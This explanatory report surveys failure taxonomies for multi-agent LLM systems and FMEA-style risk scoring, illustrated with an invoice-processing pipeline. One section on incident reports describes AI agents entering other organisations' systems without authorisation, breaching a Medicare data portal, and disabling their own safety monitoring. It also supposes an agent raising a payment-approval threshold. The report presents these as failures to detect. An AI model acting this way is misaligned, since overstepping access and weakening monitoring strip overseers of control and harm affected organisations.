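A company can look only for failures it has thought of, and the invoice company's list has three entries so far. It can find more by reading execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote, which tools they used and what the tools returned. It can also reason from a theory of how agents and people should communicate, or collect reports of incidents in real use. These three methods find different failures, and none of them shows when the list is complete.

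### MAST, a list built from traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), on which much later work relies. They counted a run as a failure if the agents did not achieve the task's objective. To find out what had gone wrong, they read more than 150 traces from five open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. Most of these teams wrote or repaired software.

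The annotators began without categories. They labelled each passage where something went wrong, compared new labels with earlier ones and grouped those that belonged together. They stopped when further traces gave them no new ideas, a point social scientists call theoretical saturation.

Three annotators then checked whether they could apply the draft list in the same way. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

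κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. On the first five traces, kappa was 0.24. The annotators split, merged and redefined modes until they agreed, then labelled five new traces and reached 0.92. On another five, they reached 0.84. The paper's headline figure, 0.88, equals the average of the last two rounds, so it seems to rest on ten traces labelled by people who had worked out the definitions together. A company's staff, reading those definitions for the first time, may agree much less.

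The finished list has 14 modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures, April 2025 | Share of failures, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | 32.3% |
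| Task verification | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The shares differ because the April and final versions of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* use different data. The April version covers just over 200 traces from seven frameworks, and the final version, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces, also from seven frameworks. One diagram in the April version gives a third set of shares, 37%, 31% and 31%. The agreement figures already appear in the April version, so they do not come from the larger dataset.

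A language model did most of the labelling, because the traces average more than 15,000 lines each. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some worked examples, and compared its labels with those from the last human round. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 with the examples and 0.58 without them. With the examples, o1 agreed with the human labels on 94% of decisions, but most of those decisions were that a failure mode was absent. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not in the human labels.

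The percentages are shares of failures, mostly in software projects run on models that are now old. Loss of conversation history made up 3.3% of failures in the April version, but F2 could affect a different share of invoices and account for a different share of the invoice pipeline's failures.

MAST also assigns a failure to the step where it began. If the reader invents an amount and the checker misses it, MAST labels the reader's error. That suits a developer who wants to fix the source, but a risk assessment has to record both errors, since a working checker would have stopped the payment.

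### Lists built from theory

A list drawn from traces can contain only what happened in them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, object that such lists tend to overlap and leave things out, because no principle decides what belongs on them. They start instead from theories of human communication, including the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what makes a conversation cooperative. From these they derive four ways in which a request to an agent can be flawed:

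- **Intention:** the goal is unclear, as in "deal with this supplier".
- **Premise:** the request assumes something false, such as an order that the company has in fact cancelled.
- **Parameter:** a necessary detail is missing, such as the bank account.
- **Expression:** the wording is ambiguous, as in "hold the March invoice" when there are two.

The categories are useful for designing tests. Bao and colleagues took tasks that at least two of three models could complete with full information and added one of these flaws to each. Performance fell by about 40%, and in 70% of cases agents went ahead with high-risk actions instead of asking for clarification.

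Categories based on theory still overlap. The request to hold the March invoice, for example, fits two categories because it is ambiguous and lacks an invoice number. The scheme is complete only for flawed requests, so it has no category for a reader that receives a clear invoice and invents the amount.

The list from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is broader. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes for agents that one organisation controls:

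- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's erratic errors spread to others.
- **Communication failures:** agents misinterpret or lose information, or talk in circles.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want.
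- **Mixed-motive dynamics:** each agent pursues a reasonable objective of its own, and the group does worse as a result.

Monoculture collapse is missing from MAST, probably because MAST labels one trace at a time. If the reader and the checker both misread a supplier's layout, the trace contains two errors but no sign that they are related. An analyst would have to compare many traces, or know that both agents use the same model, to suspect a shared weakness.

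### Newer lists and what MAST lacks

Two lists from October 2026 are again based on traces, but from other kinds of system. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds and ended with a wrong one. They fixed six broad categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and use of tools and evidence. A language model proposed finer labels within each category, and the researchers grouped the failures that did not fit and added new labels for them.

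To test the list's coverage, annotators who did not know the categories read 200 of the failed debates and described the errors in their own words. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the six broad categories and 93.4% fitted a finer label. This is a good test of whether the list covers the errors people notice in a debate, but it cannot reveal failures that leave no trace in it.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. This difference is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends wrongly has not recovered. An invoice company that reads only the traces of wrong payments may attribute them to a failure mode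 that is just as common in correct payments.

The other list concerns agents that work for different people or organisations and cannot see one another's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) derives 20 modes from more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the 20, wording-driven discovery, has no counterpart in MAST. The agents had a directory of their colleagues, but they contacted them mainly when the task's wording mentioned the documents a colleague held. If an agent had to notice the gap itself, it often contacted nobody. In an antitrust case, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided", although another agent in the directory had it.

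Suppose the invoice company adds a warehouse agent that knows which deliveries arrived damaged. The matcher's instructions tell it only to compare the invoice with the order, so it never contacts the warehouse agent, and the company pays for damaged goods. The nearest entries in MAST cover withholding information and failing to clarify an unclear message. Neither describes this failure, because the warehouse agent was never asked and the matcher received no unclear message. Several of the frameworks studied for MAST use a central orchestrator to direct the agents, which may be why this failure did not appear in their traces.

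Cemri and colleagues deliberately left inefficiency, cost and security out of MAST to concentrate on whether agents complete their tasks. Under MAST's definition of failure, a run from one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios would count as a success even though one of the two agents disclosed confidential information before they agreed on a settlement. The $24,000 settlement passed all ten checks of the outcome.

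The lists also treat the invoice pipeline's three failures differently. One reasonable way to place them is this:

| List | F1: invented amount | F2: lost instruction | F3: approval without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | No entry of its own | Losing conversation history, or withholding information | No or incomplete verification |
| Reid and colleagues | Cascading reliability failure | Communication failure | Conformity bias, or deficient theory of mind |
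| Pitre and colleagues | Use of tools and evidence | Use of tools and evidence | Consensus |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Outside its scope | Scope distortion, in which delegation drops a constraint | No re-check of another agent's claim |
| Bao and colleagues | Outside its scope, unless the invoice is flawed | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

Hallucination is especially hard to classify. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for agents, links it to three MAST modes: restarting the conversation, drifting off the task, and acting against one's own reasoning. An invoice company using MAST as its checklist could easily overlook F1, because no entry would prompt anyone to ask about invented facts.

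### How reliably can people and models classify a failure?

Once a company has a list, someone must decide which entry a failure matches and where in the run it began. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, provide the best evidence on how well people do this. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three frameworks and condensed MAST into four categories: breaking a constraint, repeating or stalling, leaving a problem unresolved, and acting inconsistently with the plan or its outcome. For each run, three trained annotators independently marked every category that applied, the main category, and the earliest step where someone could have acted on the error.

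| Decision | Runs on which all three annotators agreed |
|---|---|
| Main category | 85.6% |
| Step where the failure began | 73.9% |
| Exact set of categories | 52.2% |
| Everything, including the type of step | 39.2% |

Agreement among the three annotators on the main category was 0.62, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement was lowest, at 0.37, on whether an agent was repeating itself without progress. A fourth annotator then reviewed every case and set the final label. In 100 cases, the final label did not fully match any of the three original answers. It also differed from the original answer in 23 of the 210 cases where all three annotators had agreed completely.

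Sun and colleagues had similar difficulty with their puzzles. Four experts reached a kappa of only about 0.40 when judging whether an agent's statements were grounded in the information it had. These results are a better guide than MAST's 0.88 to the level of agreement an ordinary company should expect, particularly because Luan and colleagues tested many more cases.

Models also classify failures differently, even when given identical material. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of failures were silent: the run finished normally, but the output was plausible and unusable. They used three models to classify failures, giving each the final response, the correct answer and the same list of failure types. When the final response was an apology that the agent's tools could not answer the question, one model classified it as empty and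 another as a wrong fact.

The models also struggled to recognise crashes and timeouts, because they had no record of what the software did during the run. In one pattern, agents kept producing the right answer in a review loop that never ended, and a model that had only the text could count this as a success. The invoice company should therefore store error codes, timings and tool results along with the agents' messages.

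People can disagree about why a system failed without anyone being mistaken. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, and that asking a model repeatedly can bring out more of them. Newer models were not always better at the task. In a risk assessment, recording two plausible labels is safer than forcing a choice, because each may call for a different test.

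### Symptoms and causes

Most labels describe symptoms, and a symptom, like the wrong number in the reader's record, can have several causes. If the checker approves an invoice that is on hold, an annotator may reasonably record incomplete verification, but the cause could be that the software cut the email, the matcher's note omitted it or the checker ignored it. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this problem for missing information in general. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, add that an early error can spread through many later steps, making it hard to tell where it started.

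Correcting a wrong answer can leave the cause of the failure in place. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the web pages they extracted did not contain the observations. When the researchers ran the task again, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, but stated that it had relied on general historical patterns. The agents still had no evidence for the answer, even though it was now correct.

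Complete reruns with no changes reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero, so a successful rerun is weak evidence of a repair. To test a cause more directly, Luan and colleagues recorded every model response and tool result in a failed run. They could then restart the system, feed it the recorded results up to a chosen step, change something at that step and let the rest run live. Everything before the change stays the same, so it cannot explain a different outcome.

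The invoice company could replay a wrong approval up to the checker's turn, then run the checker 20 times with the missing email added and 20 times without it. If the checker approves the payment in 18 of the runs without the email and in none of the runs with it, the missing email is very probably the cause of that approval. To find out why the email was missing, the company would have to repeat the test at an earlier step.

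### What incident reports add

Traces from experiments rarely include everything that happens in a working business, because researchers choose the tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. It also cites practitioners' lists that include more ordinary software faults, such as timeouts and failed scheduled jobs. The invoice company, for example, may pay a supplier twice if the bank's payment tool times out after sending the money and the payer tries again.

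OpenAI's incident reports from 2026 add failures that go beyond the assigned task. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October 2026). Shekkizhar and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of agents that entered other organisations' systems without authorisation while pursuing their tasks. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). In two further cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026).

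The monitoring cases suggest a failure mode missing from the invoice company's list. An agent that has access to the pipeline's settings and is told to clear a backlog might raise the payment amount above which a person must give approval. F1, F2 and F3 all describe failures in which the controls stay as the company set them. The Medicare case also shows how long a failure can go unreported, and a trace of the agent's actions would not reveal that delay.

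Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how common a failure is. They seldom include the number of runs without an incident, and the organisation responsible often decides what to publish. They also over-represent failures that somebody notices. Suppliers are more likely to complain when they are underpaid than when they are overpaid, so the company's complaints file will contain more underpayments even if the reader makes both errors equally often.

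### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Cemri and colleagues stopped analyzing traces when new ones gave them no new ideas, but that result applies only to the systems and tasks in their sample. Running a task only once can also miss failures, even when the task is familiar. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed in at least one repeat.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* gathers more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers and sorts them into six clusters. It cites the overlap between independent papers as evidence for its scheme, but acknowledges that another team might draw the boundaries differently. The overlap is good evidence that the shared categories are real, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because papers that rely on similar benchmarks can all miss the same failure.

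If conditions stay the same, a company can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how complete its list of failure modes is. The chance that the next failure will have a new mode is roughly the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures examined. Suppose the company reads 200 failed invoices, assigns each a single main failure mode, and finds 15 modes, 6 of which occurred only once. The estimate is 6/200, so about 3% of further failures would not fit the list.

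That figure depends on how finely the company divides failure modes and on whether its staff recognise a failure when they read one. It also does not measure how harmful the unseen failures would be.

The company can list wrong outputs more completely than it can list their causes. A payment request has a fixed set of fields, so payments can go wrong in only three ways. The request can have an error in at least one field, such as the account, amount, currency or date, the company can make a payment it should not have made at all, or it can fail to make one it should have made. The company can design checks from this list without knowing why an error occurs. The list does not cover harm that involves no payment request, such as an agent emailing one supplier's bank details to another.

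## How are severity, occurrence and detection scored?

Once the invoice company has a list of failure modes, it must decide which to deal with first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure arises, and detection is how hard it is to catch in time. A high detection score therefore means the failure is likely to be missed. The method dates back to a 1949 US military procedure. NASA used it in the Apollo programme, and Ford introduced it to car making in the 1970s.

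### The steps of an FMEA

A widely used version comes from a 2019 handbook by two car-industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that the two had different methods until then, so suppliers had to prepare separate analyses for different customers. The joint procedure has seven steps:

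1. **Preparation.** The company forms a team from several departments, sets the scope and collects earlier analyses and records of past failures.
2. **Structure.** The team draws the process as a flow chart, here from reader to matcher to checker to payer.
3. **Function.** It writes down what each step must do, such as "record the amount printed on the invoice".
4. **Failure.** It lists the ways each function can fail, with their causes and effects.
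5. **Risk.** It notes the measures already in place and rates severity, occurrence and detection.
6. **Optimisation.** It chooses remedies, gives each one an owner and a due date, and repeats the ratings once the remedies are working.
7. **Documentation.** It reports the main risks and actions to managers and customers.

Whether something counts as a cause, a mode or an effect depends on which part of the process the team is analysing. A wrong payment is an effect when the team analyses the reader, but a failure mode when it analyses the whole pipeline. The team has to choose one level and keep to it, or the same failure will appear on the worksheet several times.

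### What the numbers stand for

Ratings depend on their definitions, and the car industry wrote its definitions for factories. The Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a list of corrections to the 2019 text, includes health or safety risks to production workers at a severity of 10 and having to scrap a whole production run at 8. The original text listed acute risks to workers at 10 and chronic risks at 8, so the correction could raise a chronic hazard's rating by two points. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, another scale for processes, bases severity on the customer's reaction, from slight annoyance at 2 or 3 to a high degree of dissatisfaction at 7 or 8.

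Occurrence scales differ even when they give frequencies. On one textbook scale, a 5 means about one failure in 500 events, and on another it means one in 10,000. For a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month, a 5 would mean about 20 failures a month on the first scale and one on the second.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses scales from a group of American medical physicists. The occurrence scale runs from a failure rate below 0.01% to one above 5%. The detection scale is based on the chance that a failure goes unnoticed and runs from below 0.01% to above 20%, so a check that catches three-quarters of all failures would get the worst possible rating.

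The invoice company writes its own definitions before it rates anything:

| Rating | Severity: worst credible effect | Occurrence: invoices affected per month | Detection: share that existing checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody would notice | None expected | Almost none |
| 2–3 | Minor extra work | 1–20 | Up to 20% |
| 4–6 | A wrong payment that the company can recover | 21–200 | 21–60% |
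| 7–8 | A large payment that is hard to recover | 201–1,000 | 61–90% |
| 9–10 | A loss that threatens the business, or an unlawful payment | More than 1,000 | More than 90% |

### The worksheet for the invoice pipeline

The three ratings multiply to give the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams traditionally start with the highest numbers. The company's worksheet also includes the last check before the money leaves, in which a clerk skims the list of payments each day.

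| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | S | O | D | RPN | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the reader records an amount that is not on the invoice | The total is missing or illegible, and the form has no "unreadable" option | The company pays the wrong sum | The checker compares the amount with the order | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 | Add the option, and have code test that the invoice lines add up |
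| F2: the matcher loses an instruction to withhold payment | The software passes on only the 20 latest emails | The company pays a bill it meant to dispute | The clerk may recognise the supplier | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 | Store holds in a field that blocks payment |
| F3: the checker takes the matcher's note as proof of a check | The checker treats the comparison as the matcher's job | An unverified payment goes out | The clerk's list does not show whether a check took place | 7 | 3 | 7 | 147 | Make the checker record both amounts, and have code compare them |

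The occurrence ratings for F1 and F2 come from the company's counts of about 60 invented amounts and 8 lost instructions a month. The occurrence rating for F3 and all three detection ratings are the team's judgement, because nobody has counted unwarranted approvals or measured how many errors the checks catch. F2 gets a 10 for severity because the worst case is a very large payment to a supplier close to bankruptcy, which the company might never recover.

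A team normally rates each failure as if it were the only one. This is awkward for F3, which does no harm on a correct invoice, so its severity of 7 applies only when something else has also gone wrong. F1's detection rating of 4 is too low whenever F3 occurs, because it is based on the checker making its comparison.

Some organisations set an RPN above which they must act. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a study of automated radiotherapy planning, classifies anything above 125 as high risk. Barsalou uses a threshold of 100 in his own study but advises against thresholds in real work. All three invoice failures would require action at a threshold of 100, but only F3 would at 125.

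Remedies usually lower the occurrence or detection rating. If the new field for holds lowers F2's detection rating from 6 to 2, its RPN falls from 120 to 40, but its severity stays at 10. To reduce severity, the company would have to change the process so that the same error does less damage, for example by delaying large payments for two days so it can cancel them.

Mercolli and colleagues instead ignore existing checks in the first round of scoring, to avoid bias. Their example is a machine-learning model that marks tumours on medical scans. With no evidence that the model is robust, they assume it is not and rate this lack of robustness 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, an RPN of 240. A hardware failure scores only 5. They would then lower the detection rating if physicians who review the scans can reliably recognise a faulty result.

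This order suits a failure whose mechanism nobody understands, because the team starts from the worst assumption and has to justify every reduction. If the invoice company ignored the checker and gave F1 a detection rating of 10, F1's RPN would be 300 instead of 120. Two worksheets are therefore comparable only if both teams followed the same rule about existing checks.

### Action priority

F1 and F2 have the same RPN, although one involves a recoverable overpayment and the other might bankrupt the company. The 2019 handbook addresses this with a new ranking, the action priority, which "replaces the risk priority number" according to *White Paper FMEA* (2023) from VDA QMC, the German association's quality centre. A later standard from SAE, an engineering body, allows either.

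The team looks up the three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection, and assigns a high, medium or low priority. A high priority calls for a remedy or a written explanation of why existing measures are enough. A medium priority should have one or the other, and a low priority needs neither. Barsalou stresses that the priority indicates how urgently to act and is not a measure of risk.

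Barsalou also condenses the table into a one-page matrix, shown below for the invoice failures. The last column is severity multiplied by occurrence, an older way of ranking failures that leaves out detection.

| Failure | Severity band | Occurrence band | Detection band | Action priority | RPN | Severity × occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4–6 | 4–5 | 2–4 | Low | 120 | 30 |
| F2 | 9–10 | 2–3 | 5–6 | Medium | 120 | 20 |
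| F3 | 7–8 | 2–3 | 7–10 | Medium | 147 | 21 |

With the same nine ratings, F3 ranks first by RPN, F1 ranks first by severity and occurrence, and F2 and F3 tie for first by action priority. The handbook also recommends that senior managers review any high- or medium-priority item with a severity of 9 or 10, which would include F2 but not F3.

Detection has the least weight in the table, but it can still decide the priority. With its severity and occurrence unchanged, F2 would be low priority at a detection rating of 4, medium at 6 and high at 7. That rating depends on how often a clerk recognises a supplier's name on a list, and the team has only guessed that frequency.

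Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings, with every value from 1 to 10 equally common, to test whether the new ranking saves work. In 5,141 sets the RPN was at least 100 and so required action, while 3,199 had a high action priority. Adding the medium priorities raised the second count to about 5,250, and its difference from the RPN count was not statistically significant. The saving therefore comes from not acting on medium priorities. About 13% of the low priorities had an RPN of 100 or more, as F1 does. Real worksheets don't contain every rating equally often, so a company should not expect the same proportions.

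### Criticality and the four severity levels

Engineers with good failure data can replace the occurrence rating with a calculation. In criticality analysis, the criticality of a failure mode is

C = λ × α × β × t

where λ is how often the part fails per hour, α is the share of those failures that take this form, β is the probability that the failure then has the stated effect, and *t* is the operating time. Suppose that a relay fails twice per million hours, that 55% of its failures are failures to trip, and that half of these cause an accident. Over 1,000 hours, the expected number of such accidents is 0.000002 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 0.00055. Adding up the results for all failure modes with effects of the same severity gives the criticality of the part.

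Engineers can look up α for relays and resistors in published databases. MAST also gives the percentage of failures of each type, but the invoice company could not use those percentages for α without first showing that its own failures are distributed the same way.

When the data are missing, engineers assign categories instead. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety, has four levels of severity: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. An assessor chooses a severity level and a probability level, from frequent to improbable, then looks up the risk in a matrix, which has no detection rating. A catastrophic but improbable event and a negligible but frequent one are both medium risk.

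The standard also defines the levels in dollars. In the previous edition, a loss of $5,000 was negligible, and the 2012 edition raised the amounts. By that measure, nearly every mistake the invoice pipeline could make would be negligible, so a company that borrows the levels has to redefine them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) redefines them for AI pipelines that process documents.

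| Level | Harm to people in the military standard | Failure of an AI pipeline, as Boston and colleagues define it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | The whole process can no longer be trusted | Stop automated processing and escalate |
| L2, critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
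| L3, marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | Results are worse but still usable | Check samples from time to time |
| L4, negligible | An injury that costs no working day | Operations are hardly affected | Handle automatically or postpone |

### Severity levels as a filter

Boston and colleagues used these levels to sort warnings from a running system, whereas FMEA normally helps a team plan ahead. A company that monitors every step of an agent pipeline can easily collect more warnings than its staff can read. The procedure has four stages: classify the failure, rate its risk, rank it against the others and choose a response. The risk rating covers severity, probability and exposure. Exposure replaces detection and measures how much of the system a failure affects and for how long.

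The procedure was tested on an unfinished pipeline that audits company accounts, using artificial invoices, purchase orders and bank statements for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, the pipeline ran once on clean documents and once on a set with a single injected error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier. The other 20 had only a clean run, which made 220 runs in all.

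The pipeline had two known defects. One step read every document as if it were an invoice, and another was supposed to compare documents but never received any. As a result, the pipeline itself reported no errors. The monitors were fixed rules and statistical tests that examined how the pipeline had processed the documents, such as how many fields it had filled in and how long each step had taken.

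The monitors produced 10,453 findings:

| Kind of monitor | Findings | Level | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a single run | 10,136 | L3 | 0 |
| Comparing a run with the others | 74 | L3 | 0 |
| Comparing a run with the others | 23 | L2 | 23 |
| Checking that all expected documents went through | 220 | L2 | 220 |

With sorting, people would therefore have had to review only 243 findings, about 2% of the total. One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run because the pipeline misread the same kinds of document each time. The monitors that compared runs usually raised nothing, which suggests an intermittent problem.

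However, 220 of the 243 findings came from a fault in the test setup. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so the monitor checked for 20 documents in every run when there were only 10. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that without that monitor, the reduction would be larger, from 10,233 findings to 23. Their abstract still presents the monitor's result as revealing a gap in the pipeline. A reviewer who followed the procedure would have spent about 90% of the time on a nonexistent problem.

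The sorting also used severity alone. Boston and colleagues explain that probability and exposure require data from real deployments, which the test could not provide. They assigned each monitor a severity level in advance and sorted every finding by its monitor's level. The reduction in workload therefore depends on how they labelled the monitors, and the experiment did not test whether those labels matched the harm a failure would cause. No finding fell into the highest or lowest level.

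Most seriously, the findings did not reveal the injected errors. Boston and colleagues had expected variation in the monitors to distinguish runs with errors from clean ones, but across the 100 pairs the two looked the same. They attribute this to the defects, which affected every document equally and masked everything else. They conclude that a company should repair such defects before it tries to detect individual errors. This is sensible advice, but they tested only the first of the three development stages they describe.

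If the invoice company labels all of the reader's errors L3, an amount wrong by $5 and one wrong by $500,000 will both go unchecked until the next sample. The company would do better to set the level for each payment by the sum at stake, which the software already has.

### How other work on language models assigns ratings

Much of the other work on agents uses simpler ratings, often presented as judgements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates twelve example failures as critical or high, considering how widely the harm could spread, whether it can be undone, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could notice in time. It calls the ratings illustrative and says nobody has validated them empirically. Each rating combines severity with detection, so a reader can't tell whether a failure is critical because it is very harmful or because it is hard to notice.

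Two studies combine only likelihood and harm. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies the two for attacks on a healthcare system, basing likelihood on the most plausible route to each harmful outcome. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) scores an agent's use of tools from 3 for no risk down to 0 for likely severe harm. Likely mild harm and possible severe harm both score 1, much as F1 and F2 share an RPN of 120.

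Severity can also change how a measured failure rate should be read. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five language models. Forty-five of the questions named something that does not exist, so any detailed answer had to be invented. An ordinary hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although they could lead a clinician to do very different things. Allaf and Ozcan therefore sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers. The invoice company could also sort the reader's errors by severity, since a wrong account number can send the whole payment to a stranger, while a wrong order number may only delay it.

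A few approaches try to make the judgements easier to check. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe a method from Singapore's government technology agency in which assessors rate impact and likelihood out of five and write down a reason for each score. They suggest listing only risks supported by research or a real case. Written reasons let someone else see what would change a score, though they don't make it right. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) uses expert ratings in a larger calculation and leaves replacing them with measurements from real deployments to future work.

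A rating can be wrong if the tests behind it are flawed. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) identifies 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and scores them for likelihood and severity. All 26 benchmarks it examined had significant weaknesses in at least one of five areas, including correctness and consistency. If the invoice company bases an occurrence rating on a published benchmark, it should record which one.

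A company can also ask a language model to fill in the worksheet, though models seem more useful for suggesting failures than for rating them. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), models speed up the writing and suggest new failures, but their ratings are inconsistent and people need to check them. In the radiotherapy study, models proposed 79 failure modes that earlier analyses had missed. Only three scored above 125, and all three concerned unclear roles and accountability between staff and the automated system, a problem similar to the one in F3.

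## How far can subjective scores be trusted?

The risk priority number can mislead because the ratings may be wrong, and because multiplying them can put failures in the wrong order even when every rating is right. Engineers have proposed many alternatives to multiplication. The ratings are the harder problem for a pipeline whose failure mechanisms nobody fully understands, because several of them stand for rates that nobody has measured.

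### Arithmetic on ranks

Ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal, meaning they rank things without fixing the distances between them. On the invoice company's worksheet, F1 (the invented amount) has an occurrence rating of 5 and F2 (the lost instruction) has a 2, so F1's rating is two and a half times as high. But the company counted about 60 invented amounts and 8 lost instructions a month, so F1 is about seven and a half times as frequent. Multiplying the ratings treats them as if they were quantities like those counts.

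Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" for this reason and because the scale has gaps, very different failures can tie, and small changes in a rating have uneven effects. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, report that three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different values, which leaves 88% of the scale empty. No multiple of 11 can occur, and the next value below 1,000 is 900. A team might read a gap of 100 points as a large difference in risk, although lowering one rating by one point can produce it.

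Ties are common because there are many combinations of ratings but few possible scores. For example, 24 combinations give 120, the score of both F1 and F2. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, note that ratings of 8, 1 and 1 give the same result as 2, 2 and 2. If the 8 is for severity, a serious failure that almost never happens ties with a trivial one that is slightly more frequent and slightly harder to catch.

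The effects are uneven because one extra point on any rating raises the score by the product of the other two. One more point of occurrence adds 24 to F1 (6 × 4), taking it from 120 to 144, but adds 60 to F2 (10 × 6), taking it from 120 to 180 and from joint last to first. Both F2 scores are correct under the company's own scale, because eight instructions are lost a month and occurrence ratings of 2 and 3 both mean 1 to 20 invoices a month.

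### A comparison with money lost

Suppose the company later audits every payment from one month. It counts the failures, works out what share its checks missed, and averages the loss from those. To avoid counting the same loss twice, the audit counts an F3 failure (an unverified approval) only when the invoice has some fault other than F1 or F2, such as being a duplicate. The expected loss is the number of failures multiplied by the share missed and by the average loss.

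| Failure | Failures in the month | Share caught | Loss per missed failure | Expected loss | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 40 | 90% | $2,000 | $8,000 | 120 |
| F2 | 5 | 40% | $50,000 | $150,000 | 120 |
| F3 | 10 | 30% | $5,000 | $35,000 | 147 |

F1 and F2 have the same RPN, but F2 costs almost nineteen times as much. F3 has the highest RPN but costs less than a quarter as much as F2. Even if the count were wrong and only one instruction were lost a month instead of five, F2's expected loss would be $30,000, still well above F1's.

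The team's guess at F1's detection rating explains part of the mismatch. A rating of 4 means that the checks miss at least 21% of invented amounts, but the audit found that they miss 10%. A corrected rating of 2 or 3 would lower F1's RPN to 60 or 90 and break the tie correctly. F3 would still rank above F2, even though the audit figures fit both failures' occurrence and detection ratings. The formula causes this error because F2's severity rating is only 1.4 times F3's, while its loss per missed failure is ten times as large.

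Expected loss is an average and can hide a rare disaster, so the company should also look at the worst case. But if it has figures in dollars, it gains nothing by converting them into ratings and multiplying those.

### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

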